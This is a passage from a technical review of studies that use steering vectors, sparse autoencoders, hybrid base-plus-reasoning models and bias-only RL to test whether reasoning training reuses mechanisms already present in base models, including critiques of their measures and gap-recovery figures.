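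The base model's vector from layer 10 had no significant positive score for words like "Wait", so later layers must turn the signal into those words. Vectors from late layers raised the words' scores but were less effective at steering. This fits the idea that distillation changed how later layers respond to an existing signal. However, the later layers may produce only the word "Wait" with no real revision after it, since the scores would be the same either way.

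### A good lever but a poor detector

Ward and colleagues measured how strongly the distilled model's activations pointed along the direction during unsteered reasoning. The direction was active in many places where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. This suggests that the direction does not by itself determine when the model backtracks. In their example trace, about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, the direction is active through much of the text.

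They suggest that the direction is one of several signals that the model combines. Suppose the direction is the first of three signals, and the model backtracks when their sum exceeds 10. At an ordinary token, the signals might be 4, 1 and 2, which add up to 7. Steering that adds 2 to the first signal raises the total only to 9, so the model doesn't backtrack. Adding 5 raises it to 12, which triggers a backtrack. At another token, the signals might be 0, 6 and 5, and the model backtracks even though the first signal is 0. This would explain why the direction is so often active, why its activity predicts backtracking poorly, and why steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. This is still a hypothesis, because the team did not identify any of the other signals.

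It is also unclear what the direction represents. Ward and colleagues investigated whether it represents something like uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. More recent work shows that a confidence signal can at least have this kind of effect. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled Qwen model. Each time a model proposed an answer and could either stop or reconsider, they appended a sentence asking for its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activation in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence ones.

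Subtracting this confidence vector right after a proposed answer raised the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word, such as "Wait" or "But", by 36 to 42 percentage points. Adding it lowered the probability by 22 to 34 points. A vector computed directly from the difference between final answers and answers the model went on to reconsider was about as effective at changing this probability. Yet the two vectors were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 around the layers where the confidence vector worked best. The second vector also had little effect on the confidence the models reported.

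Two nearly unrelated directions can therefore control the same behavior in one model, which makes it more plausible that backtracking depends on several signals. We also can't infer much about what a vector represents from its success in triggering backtracking. The signal from Ward and colleagues could be low confidence or something else that leads to the same words.

Cheng and colleagues also measured the confidence signal without steering. In Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, whose training included RL, it correlated with whether the model settled on its answer (0.49 and 0.64). The distilled model showed no such correlation, although the signal tracked the probability of a backtracking word in all three models. RL might strengthen the link between confidence and stopping, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell. The team didn't study the base models, so their results don't show whether the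 confidence direction existed before reasoning training. They also point out that a model may not normally use a direction as strongly as steering does.

### What the word count misses

The main result from Ward and colleagues depends on counting "wait" and "hmm". They compared sentences containing "wait" with GPT-4o's labels on 300 questions about basic logic, geometry and probability. Without steering, GPT-4o labeled 63% of the "wait" sentences as backtracking, and the word appeared in 65% of all the sentences it labeled that way. At the highest steering strength in this comparison, GPT-4o labeled only 48% of the "wait" sentences as backtracking.

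GPT-4o made mistakes too, partly because it labeled some backtracking as uncertainty. When the researchers read the flagged sentences, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking. That is enough to support the result in the distilled model, where the vector had a large effect. The researchers did not test whether the extra backtracking improved the answers.

Counting "wait" and "hmm" is a less reliable measure of backtracking in the base model. The researchers checked this measure only on text from the distilled model, which had learned to write "Wait" from DeepSeek-R1's traces. A base model may reconsider a step in other words, and the count would then miss it. The absence of these words shows that the vector did not make Llama-3.1-8B backtrack in the distilled model's style, but the vector may still have affected how the base model reasoned.

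The experiment also covers only one pair of models. Ward and colleagues call it an existence proof and say other model families and sizes need testing. The reasoning model was distilled, so the result is only indirect evidence about RL.

### Bringing out reflection in Qwen2.5

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion about base models. They counted a response as reflective if it contained any of 17 words and phrases, such as "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider". On MATH500, 0.6% of responses from the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B were reflective, compared with almost all of those from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The two models are not an exact before-and-after pair, because DeepSeek made the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a related model with extra mathematical training.

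A low rate could mean that the base model can't reflect, or that its own reasoning rarely reaches a point that calls for reflection. To distinguish these possibilities, the team gave the base model the distilled model's reasoning up to just before a word such as "wait" and checked whether the base model produced a reflective word itself. It did so in 18.6% of cases.

This large increase shows that the base model can sometimes predict reflection from the preceding text, though even with the inserted text it failed to reflect about four times out of five. But the inserted text also sets a style. The distilled model's traces open with phrases like "Okay, so I need to" and read like someone thinking aloud, so "wait" is a natural continuation. A control using equally informal reasoning from points where the distilled model did not reflect would help show how much of the increase comes from style.

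A model can also use a reflective word without reflecting usefully. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples of spontaneous reflection, Qwen works on a problem about a sequence that is partly arithmetic and partly geometric. The eighth step of its numbered solution is to "reconsider" the relationship between the two parts, but its final answer is 2 instead of the correct 504.

The team then collected the models' activations at the token right before each "wait", often a full stop, and compared them with activations at the same kinds of token where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. Matching the tokens ensured that punctuation itself could not explain the difference. They plotted the activations with UMAP, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions while trying to keep similar points together. Reflective and non-reflective cases formed separate clusters in both the distilled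 and base models, and the separation became clearer in later layers.

The clusters are consistent with the finding that a base model carries information about upcoming backtracks, but they don't show how strong or specific that information is, since a UMAP plot gives no error rate. The clusters could also differ for a less interesting reason. At the token right before "wait", the model is already computing the probability that "wait" comes next, and any model that predicts text well will do this differently in the two cases. Ward and colleagues used an earlier window, which is less exposed to this problem.

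### Turning up a signal that is already there

Zhu and colleagues computed a reflection vector v from the difference between the average activations in the two groups, but they did not simply add it. They changed each activation h according to

$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\, v\, \langle h, v \rangle$$

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the inner product, which is large when h already points along v. Take v = (2, 0) and α = 0.5. The activation (1, 3) has an inner product of 2 with v and becomes (3, 3). The activation (−1, 3) has an inner product of −2 and becomes (−3, 3), so it moves away from the reflective side. Ordinary steering with the same α would add (1, 0) to both. The rule from Zhu and colleagues amplifies whatever the model's activations already contain along the direction, while ordinary steering supplies the signal whether or not there was any to begin with.

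Amplifying the signal raised accuracy on MATH500 from 27.5% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 44.8% to 56.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 44.0% to 57.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. All three also wrote longer responses. Length alone does not explain the gains, because appending "wait" to Qwen2.5-7B's short responses lengthened them more than steering did (to about 4,000 tokens, compared with 2,700) but raised accuracy only to 46.0%.

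Another plausible explanation is that the vector helped the models finish their solutions and state their answers properly. The unsteered scores were suspiciously low. In the gap-recovery experiments described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B solved 63.9% of MATH500 without steering, more than it solved here with steering. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, the unsteered model scored 16.2%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so many of its responses probably contained no readable answer. Steering could raise the MATH500 score by fixing such responses, without increasing backtracking. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy and length for the steered base models, but not how often the models reflected.

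In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) used a more controlled task. They gave Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma3-4B (apparently the instruction-tuned version) the flawed GSM8K solutions from the OLMo-2 experiments, followed by a single cue. Qwen averaged 5% accuracy and Gemma 15% after direct-answer cues such as "Answer", about 30% and 34% after neutral symbols, and 40% and 59% after reflective cues such as "Wait".

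They then computed a vector from the difference between the direct-answer cues and the reflective ones, and added it at a neutral cue. This generally raised accuracy, but less than an explicit reflective cue did. Subtracting the vector had a larger effect, so reflection was easier to suppress than to induce. The vector contrasts answering immediately with continuing to reason, and some of the gain may therefore come from further reasoning of any kind. Still, steering can make a model without reasoning training more likely to repair a flawed solution, at least when it is given that solution.

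### Why the studies disagree

The three studies steered different models with different vectors and measured different things.

| Study | Models without reasoning training | Vector | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Recorded 13 to 8 tokens before a backtrack; added | Share of "wait" and "hmm" | No increase |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Recorded just before "wait"; amplified | Accuracy and length | Both rose on most tests |
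| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-4B | Contrast between "Answer" and "Wait" cues; added at the cue | Accuracy on flawed solutions | Rose, but less than with an explicit cue |

The choice of model probably explains some of the disagreement. In the Countdown experiments, Qwen2.5-3B reflected more before RL than a Llama model of the same size, so a vector may have more existing behavior to draw on in Qwen. The gain in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows that the effect also occurs outside Qwen, but instruction tuning had already changed that model, so its result can't be compared directly with a failure in the Llama base model.

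The vectors were also recorded at different points. A signal recorded right before "wait" is probably closer to the choice of the word itself than one recorded a sentence earlier, so a base model would need fewer additional mechanisms to act on it. Zhu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5 responded best to moderate steering at several layers, whereas Ward and colleagues steered at one. Llama-3.1-8B might respond to a signal recorded closer to "wait", or to steering spread over more layers, even if it doesn't respond to the vector from layer 10.

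The most important difference between these results is that some measure accuracy and others measure whether the model writes "wait". Steering could raise a base model's accuracy without making it write "wait" if it helped the model finish its solutions but not revise them. The positive results are therefore weak evidence that base models can backtrack when steered, but they don't conflict with the claim that base models already represent something related to backtracking. The strongest support for that claim is the transfer from Llama-3.1-8B to its distilled version, where a signal recorded in the base model changed what the reasoning model did.

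## Steering a base model at moments chosen by a reasoning model

Adding one vector throughout a response is a crude test of the timing hypothesis. If reasoning training teaches a model when to check a result or change its plan, steering a base model toward the same behavior at every token gets the timing wrong. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, by Venhoff and colleagues, instead uses a reasoning model to set the timing. The base model wrote the solution while the reasoning model ran alongside it, and signals from the reasoning model determined when to steer and toward which behavior. The team released the study in October 2025 and heavily revised it for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, and the two versions reach opposite conclusions about distillation.

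### Sorting sentences into behaviors

The method needs a list of behaviors. Instead of writing one by hand, the team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. They averaged the activations within each sentence of a reasoning trace to get one vector x, from which the SAE computed

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

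Here z has one entry per feature, TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂. Suppose a dictionary has five features and a sentence scores 0.3, 4.1, 0.5, 1.8 and 0.1 on them. With k = 3, the SAE keeps 4.1, 1.8 and 0.5, and the sentence counts as an example of the second feature because that feature has the highest score.

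Venhoff and colleagues tried SAEs with 5 to 50 features and settled on 5 to 15 per model, far fewer than interpretability researchers usually use. Each feature therefore had to cover a broad type of sentence. A language model read sample sentences for each feature and wrote a title and a description. In the October version, the 15 categories for the distilled Llama model included "Planning Next Steps", "Numeric Calculation Steps" and "Verifying Intermediate Steps". The sample sentence for the last one was "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?"

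The categories seem reasonably solid. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, 14 of the 15 matched a human-written label. When the team retrained that model's SAE five times from different random starting points, 93% of the features had a match (cosine similarity above 0.7) in the other runs, compared with about 30% for large SAEs. However, according to the October appendix, features within a single SAE had cosine similarities near 1. If that also holds for the later SAEs, almost any two features would match, and the 93% would be weak evidence that the features are stable across runs.

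### One vector for each behavior

A feature that describes activations well need not change the model's behavior when added to them. The team therefore trained a separate steering vector, called a category vector, for each behavior. In the ICML version this took four steps:

1. The reasoning model wrote traces, and the base model processed the same text.
2. The researchers found the positions where the two models predicted different next tokens.
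3. At each of these positions, the SAE read the reasoning model's activation, and its strongest feature gave the category.
4. The researchers adjusted the vector for that category to make the base model predict the reasoning model's token.

The last step minimizes a loss of the form

$$L = -\sum_{t \in D} \log p_{\text{base}}\big(y_t \mid x_{<t};\ \alpha_t\, v_{c(t)}\big)$$

where D is the set of disagreements, y_t is the reasoning model's token, x_{<t} is the text before it, and v_{c(t)} is the vector for the category at that position. A small network, trained together with the vectors, sets the strength α_t. The base model's weights don't change. The vectors enter about 37% of the way through the layers, which is around layer 24 of 64 in the 32-billion-parameter models. For each pair of models, the team trained three sets of vectors and kept the set that recovered most of the gap on separate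 problems.

### Writing with two models

The finished system, which Venhoff and colleagues call a hybrid model, writes one token at a time. Both models read the solution so far and predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the SAE picks a category from the reasoning model's activation, the hybrid adds the corresponding vector to the base model's activations, and the base model then generates the token.

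For example, the base model might calculate that a triangle's area is 24 and be about to state its final answer, while the reasoning model would continue with "Let me check". If the SAE classifies this as verification, the hybrid adds the verification vector. The base model may then write "Let" or "Check", or still give its answer, because the vector only makes some tokens more likely.

One of the nine pairs in the ICML version was Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, its RL-trained counterpart. On MATH500, the base model scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%. Gap recovery was therefore

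$$\frac{81.8 - 61.1}{95.8 - 61.1} = \frac{20.7}{34.7} \approx 60\%$$

On a test of 500 problems, the hybrid solved the equivalent of about 104 more than the base model and 70 fewer than the reasoning model. This is a large gain, given that the base model's weights never changed. For the RL-trained pairs, the team steered only about 5–12% of tokens.

### The October version

The October version covered five pairs. These were its results on MATH500:

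| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

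In the abstract, Venhoff and colleagues reported the 91% and concluded that models acquire most reasoning mechanisms in pretraining and learn when to use them in later training. But four of the five reasoning models were distilled, and the fifth, QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team, had supervised training on reasoning demonstrations before its RL. The October version therefore included no model trained by RL alone, yet Venhoff and colleagues drew their main conclusion about RL and suggested that distillation might work the same way. Hu and colleagues repeated the conclusion about RL in their January 2026 survey, before the revision.

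The table also gives some idea of the noise. Qwen2.5-32B appears twice, with scores of 59.4% and 63.4% on the same test.

Most of the recovered accuracy in October probably came from ordinary steps of a worked solution, so the result is weak evidence about backtracking even if we accept the 91% recovery figure. In the pair with that recovery, the most frequently used categories on MATH500 were "Stating Known Equations" (24% of steered tokens), "Presenting Conclusions" (21%), "Numeric computations" (21%) and "Planning Next Steps" (21%). For Qwen2.5-14B, "Problem Restatement" and "Metacognitive Markers" made up 96%.

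### What the ablations found

Besides the category vectors, the October hybrid used a general "bias vector", trained to capture what all the reasoning model's sentences had in common. The team tested each part's contribution on Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, again with MATH500.

| Version of the hybrid | Accuracy | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
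| Bias vector plus random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector plus category vectors chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

The bias vector alone accounted for 13.4 of the 21 points gained. The team used a language model to compare 500 pairs of responses. The unsteered model's solutions read like terse numbered outlines, while those written with the bias vector restated the problem, explained each step and verified intermediate results. So most of the gain came from a general change in how the model wrote its solutions, which did not require choosing among behaviors.

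The remaining 7 points or so are the better evidence for timing. This gain appeared only when the right vector was applied at the right moment. Category vectors chosen at random added almost nothing, as did random vectors applied at the right moments. With 500 problems, a 7-point difference is probably real, but the differences among the three reduced versions are too small to interpret.

The random-choice test varied which behavior the hybrid steered toward at each token, so it tests timing only indirectly, though Venhoff and colleagues read the result as proof that timing is crucial. A more direct test would steer toward each behavior the same number of times but shuffle where in the solution the steering happens.

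The reasoning model also helped in a way that none of the three ablations removed. At each steered token, the October hybrid tried several steering strengths and several choices of how many preceding tokens to steer, then kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. For the smaller models, the full search covered ten strengths and five ranges of tokens, or 50 combinations. If any of the 50 produced the right digit in a calculation, the reasoning model could select it.

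Narrowing this search reduced recovery from 60.4% to 38.8% for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500 and from 56.1% to 36.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. On MATH500, the steered Llama model scored 5.4 points below the unsteered one with the narrower search and 1.8 points above it with the full search. Each comparison used the same base model and trained vectors, so the extra recovery came from giving the reasoning model more options.

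### How the conclusion changed

The ICML version has more pairs and a different method.

| | October 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | Four distilled, one mixed | Four distilled, four RL-trained, one mixed |
| Training examples for the vectors | Typical sentences of each category that the base model found improbable | Positions where the two models disagree |
| Vectors | Category vectors and a bias vector | Category vectors |
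| Steering strength | Search, with the reasoning model picking the result | Predicted by a small trained network |
| Prompt | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Minimal "Q: A:" format |
| Main result | Up to 91% recovery | About 76% for RL, 11% for distillation |

Recovery for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K fell from 56.1% to −3.4%. This fits Ward and colleagues' earlier finding that a backtracking vector had no effect in the same base model. Recovery also fell for QwQ-32B, the source of the headline figure of 91% on MATH500, to an average of only about 20% across three tests.

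Several things changed at once, so the drop has no single clear cause. Removing the 50-way search must account for some of it in the Llama model, because narrowing the search had already lowered the result by about 19 points in October. Removing the bias vector probably contributed too, since it had supplied most of the gain for QwQ-32B. These changes make the final method a cleaner test of the category vectors, but the two sets of percentages now measure different things, and the higher recovery for RL-trained models in the final version can't be compared with anything from October.

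The revision keeps the claim that RL mainly teaches timing and now supports it with four models. It no longer claims that distillation also teaches timing, and instead claims that distillation installs new mechanisms.

An earlier ICML abstract by Venhoff and colleagues counted "five RL-trained, four distilled" models, with QwQ-32B evidently among the five. The final version lists QwQ-32B separately as mixed. This is more accurate, but it also strengthens the contrast, because counting QwQ-32B as RL-trained would lower the RL average from about 76% to about 65%.

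### What goes into the averages

The figure of 11% for distillation is slightly too high. The ICML results for the four distilled pairs average about 8.5% over the three tests, and adding QwQ-32B raises the average to 10.7%, so the published figure seems to cover all five pairs that had supervised training on reasoning traces. The difference barely affects the argument. Among the distilled pairs, the two smallest recovered essentially nothing, while those with 14 and 32 billion parameters recovered about 15–20%.

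The 76% recovery for RL is an average across four models and three test sets: GSM8K, MATH500 and a further set of competition problems from the same source as MATH500. On the two harder sets, recovery was only 49–60% for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. If the average weights all twelve results equally, the other eight must average between 84% and 90%. Those eight are either on grade-school problems or from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Steering therefore failed to recover 40–51% of the larger RL-trained models' advantage on harder mathematics, where reasoning training is supposed to matter most.

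That remainder could come from new mechanisms, behaviors too specific for 15 vectors to capture, or imprecise steering. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. "Primarily" is a fair description of a 76% recovery, but it somewhat overstates a recovery of 50%.

### The size of the gap depends on the base score

The score of unsteered Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K fell from 92.6% to about 69.5% between the two versions. The model and the test were the same, so a difference in prompting or grading must explain the drop. The step-by-step instruction in the October prompt is an obvious candidate, because without it a base model may state an answer with little working.

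A change of this size can determine whether steering appears to work. Suppose a reasoning model solves 97% of GSM8K and a hybrid solves 90%. If the base model scores 69.5%, the hybrid recovers 20.5/27.5 of the gap, or about 75%. If the base model scores 92.6%, the same hybrid scores below it, and recovery is −2.6/4.4, or about −59%. Venhoff and colleagues point out that the base model and the hybrid always received identical prompts. This rules out a prompt that favors the hybrid, but a better prompt may have produced the same improvement without steering.

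The choice of grader can change the scores almost as much. Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, tried to reproduce the October results on GSM8K for the smallest pair, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its distilled counterpart. The released code graded answers with GPT-4.1 by default. To save money, Nasvytis used the code's other option, a program that extracts the final number, and then wrote an extended version that recognized more formats.

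| | October paper | Original parser | Extended parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.8% | 66.4% | 78.4% |
| Hybrid | 80.8% | 51.8% | 59.4% |
| Reasoning model | 80.8% | 63.4% | 70.2% |

Changing only the parser raised the base model's score by 12 points, because the original parser had rejected correct answers such as a boxed 18 followed by the words "dollars every day at the farmers' market". Even with the extended parser, the hybrid scored 19 points below the base model, much worse than in the paper. Nasvytis could not rule out a bug, so these results mainly show how much scores can depend on the parser, and they do not refute the paper.

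The pair was also poorly suited to testing recovery, because the reasoning model scored below its base model. With the October scores, the formula gives −3/−3, or 100% recovery, even though the hybrid scored three points below the base model. The paper sensibly reported 0% instead.

### Two tokens can close the gap

How a response starts can matter even more than the prompt. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a period followed by a blank line, and the second was the word "Okay". Fixing these tokens raised accuracy on MATH500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL-trained version of the model. The gap-recovery formula gives 109% for this result, which required no steering vectors or reasoning model.

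The researchers found these openings without looking at the correct answers. They took 20 openings that the base model was already likely to write, sampled 16 answers per opening on each of 30 training problems, and picked the opening whose answers agreed most. The same procedure found "Alright," for Qwen3-14B, which raised its MATH500 score from 72% to 87%. Responses became longer, but length doesn't explain the gain. Some other openings made Olmo's responses about twice as long as the successful opening did, and Olmo still scored lower than it did with no opening.

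This strongly supports the view that standard RL mostly draws out what a base model can already do. RL raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and after the first two tokens the base and RL-trained models made similar predictions when given the same text. The result also supports a simple version of the timing hypothesis, in which the start matters most. In another experiment, accuracy was 38% without inserting "Okay" and 69–71% when it was inserted at the first or second paragraph. Inserting it at the third to sixth paragraph lowered accuracy to 23–30%.

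It also weakens the case for the more elaborate version, a hybrid that steers toward 15 behaviors at a hundred moments. Part of the hybrid's gain may come from starting the solution well, so it should have to outperform a base model given a good opening. Venhoff and colleagues studied different models, so it's unclear how much of their 76% a well-chosen opening would recover.

Olmo-3-7B is called a base model, but the last stage of its pretraining included synthetic reasoning traces, 83% of which began with "Okay". To test whether this data gave the word its effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of it and retrained the model on the result. When responses started with "Chicken", this model scored 37.2% on MATH500, while a model trained on the unedited sample scored 2.4%. "Okay" still worked in the model trained on the edited data, and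 it had improved accuracy even before this stage of training, so the traces can't be the only source of its effect. But at least some of the behavior RL elicits from a recent base model may come from data the developers included in pretraining.

### How much of the work the reasoning model does

The reasoning model reads every token and must run for as long as the base model does, so the base model is not reasoning by itself, and replacing the reasoning model with the hybrid would not save compute. The hybrid is useful as a test of what training changed, but its value as a test depends on whether the reasoning model contributes only the timing of the steering.

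Disagreement between the two models can indicate an error by the base model as well as a good time to use a mechanism. Suppose the base model is about to write that 7 × 8 is 54, and the reasoning model predicts 56. The hybrid then steers at the token where the base model was about to make a mistake. A vector for numeric computation can't specify the digit 6, but steering with any vector at that point gives the base model another chance to get it right. Some of what is attributed to a heuristic for when to use a mechanism may therefore come from the reasoning model's better arithmetic.

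Venhoff and colleagues reply that so few vectors cannot carry the solutions to hundreds of different problems. This argument is weak because the sequence of vector choices can also carry information. In the October runs with QwQ-32B on MATH500, the hybrid steered about 98 tokens per problem. Choosing one of 15 vectors conveys up to log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits, so 98 choices could convey about 380 bits, whereas a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10. There is no reason to think the vectors did encode answers, since nothing in the training would teach them to. The ablations are better evidence than the small number of vectors, because they show that the choice of vector mattered.

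The small share of steered tokens is weaker evidence than it looks, too. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions of it, SimpleRL and the stronger DAPO. At each position, they measured how far apart the models' next-token probabilities p and q were, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$JS(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} KL(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} KL(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

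Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the base model splits two candidate tokens 60–40 and the RL-trained model splits them 40–60, the divergence is about 0.02. For 90–10 against 10–90, it is about 0.37. The divergence between the base and RL-trained models was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

The team then let the base model write, and replaced its token with one sampled from the RL-trained model wherever the divergence passed a threshold. This method used no steering vectors. On AIME 2024, replacing about 38 tokens per response, or 3.9%, raised accuracy from 8% to the 25% of SimpleRL. For DAPO, replacing about 280 tokens, or 7.8%, raised accuracy from 8% to 44%. Conversely, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each SimpleRL response lowered accuracy back to 8%.

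So a few percent of tokens can account for the whole benefit of RL, whatever produces those tokens. The hybrid steers only 5–12% of tokens, which shows that the two models rarely disagree, but not that the vectors activate verification or planning. Many of the swapped tokens in *Sparse but Critical* were ordinary words that a reader would consider interchangeable, yet swapping them changed how the solution continued. Critical moments like these need not correspond to recognizable reasoning behaviors.

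Gap recovery in this experiment may simply measure how easily a few category vectors can move the base model to the reasoning model's next token. If both models always choose their most probable token, a hybrid that produced the reasoning model's token at every disagreement would copy the reasoning model's solution. It would recover 100% of the gap, whatever mechanisms the base model had. The category vectors are trained to produce exactly those tokens.

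For RL-trained models, this should be fairly easy. Where the models diverged, the RL-trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. A small push is often enough to move a second- or third-ranked token to first. One could test this account against that of Venhoff and colleagues by counting how often the steered base model wrote the same token as the reasoning model, and checking whether the hybrid still did well when it wrote something else in the same category.

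This account is still compatible with reuse, because if RL mostly reorders tokens the base model already ranks highly, it hasn't had to teach the model much that is new. But the account casts doubt on the more specific claim that the difference between the base and reasoning models consists of a set of mechanisms plus a heuristic for when to use them.

### Did distillation add mechanisms, or did the vectors fail?

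The argument for new mechanisms in distilled models works by elimination. Distilled and RL-trained reasoning models score about equally well, and the SAEs found categories of similar quality in both. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the difference must come from the category vectors, which work in the base models of RL-trained models but fail in those of distilled ones. They present the vectors' training loss, which was also far lower for the RL-trained models, as independent confirmation.

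The two results aren't very independent, since both depend on the same vectors. If a vector can't make the base model predict the reasoning model's tokens in training, it is unlikely to do better when the hybrid uses it. Both results would follow if distilled models write less like the base model. *Sparse but Critical* found that supervised training changed the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B at many more positions than RL did, and throughout the response. The teacher's vocabulary and phrasing could cause much of this. Five to fifteen vectors would then have to correct more differences, even if the base model can verify and plan well in its own words.

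In their lay summary, Venhoff and colleagues write that the failure "means that training had taught them genuinely new skills". That is a stronger conclusion than the paper's, which leaves open that the vectors were just poor. Training three sets of vectors and keeping the best guards against an unlucky run, but not against a method that suits one kind of model better. The October results are a reason to take this possibility seriously, because the distilled 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models recovered 57–60% on MATH500 with a different method. Much of that recovery may have come from the bias vector and the search, but it shows that recovery is not always low for these distilled models.

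Differences between model families might also explain some of the contrast. All four RL-trained models are Open-Reasoner-Zero models, trained with the same recipe from Qwen2.5, which already tended to reflect more than Llama. But the average for distillation includes Llama-3.1-8B, where steering lowered accuracy.

The comparison at 32 billion parameters avoids this problem, because Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the distilled model and QwQ-32B all started from Qwen2.5-32B. Gap recovery was about 60% on MATH500 for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, and averaged roughly 15–20% across the tests for the other two. This is the study's best evidence that the kind of training matters, although it is only one comparison between particular recipes. It is also consistent with the finding that fixed vectors failed to reproduce the gains of teachers not trained by RL. Testing an RL-trained Llama model, or a Qwen model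 distilled from a teacher with a style close to its own, would help separate the effect of RL from the effect of staying close to the base model's usual text.

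## Vectors and small adapters trained to reproduce the gains

The hybrid model needed a reasoning model running beside it to choose each push. In a simpler test that needs no second model, researchers freeze all of a model's weights, add a small set of new numbers, train only those, and measure how much of the gain from full training they recover. If a few thousand numbers recover most of the gain, the frozen weights must already perform most of the computation behind it. That seems to favor reuse, though less strongly than it might appear.

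### Training a vector on reward

The smallest addition is one vector per layer. After layer ℓ, the model's activation changes to

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \delta_\ell$$

This is ordinary steering, except that nobody computes δ from recorded activations. It starts at zero, and RL adjusts it. For each problem x the model writes N answers, and the update follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\delta J = \mathbb{E}\big[a(x,y)\,\nabla_\delta \log \pi_\delta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad a(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y_i)$$

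where π_δ(y | x) is the probability that the model with the vectors added writes answer y, and r is its reward. The advantage a is the one behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without the division by the standard deviation. Full RL uses this update to change billions of weights, and here it changes only δ.

The model adds the same vector at every token of every response, so the vector contains no information about when a behavior should occur. Its effect can still vary between tokens, because it may make the model backtrack where it was already close to doing so and change nothing elsewhere. A fixed vector can therefore make a behavior more common while signals the model already computes determine when it occurs.

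### One vector per layer

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, ran this test on four models, one of them instruction-tuned. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each make about 131,000 trained numbers, in a model with 8 billion. These are the scores when training and test problems came from the same dataset:

| Model | Test | Untrained | Trained vectors | Full RL | Gap recovery |
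|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% | 80% |
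| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 92% |

Sinii and colleagues conclude that RL amplifies skills the models already had. This conclusion depends on what they call a working assumption, that a steering vector can amplify existing features but not create new ones. The experiment doesn't test that assumption, and without it the table shows only that a small change is enough to reproduce the gains.

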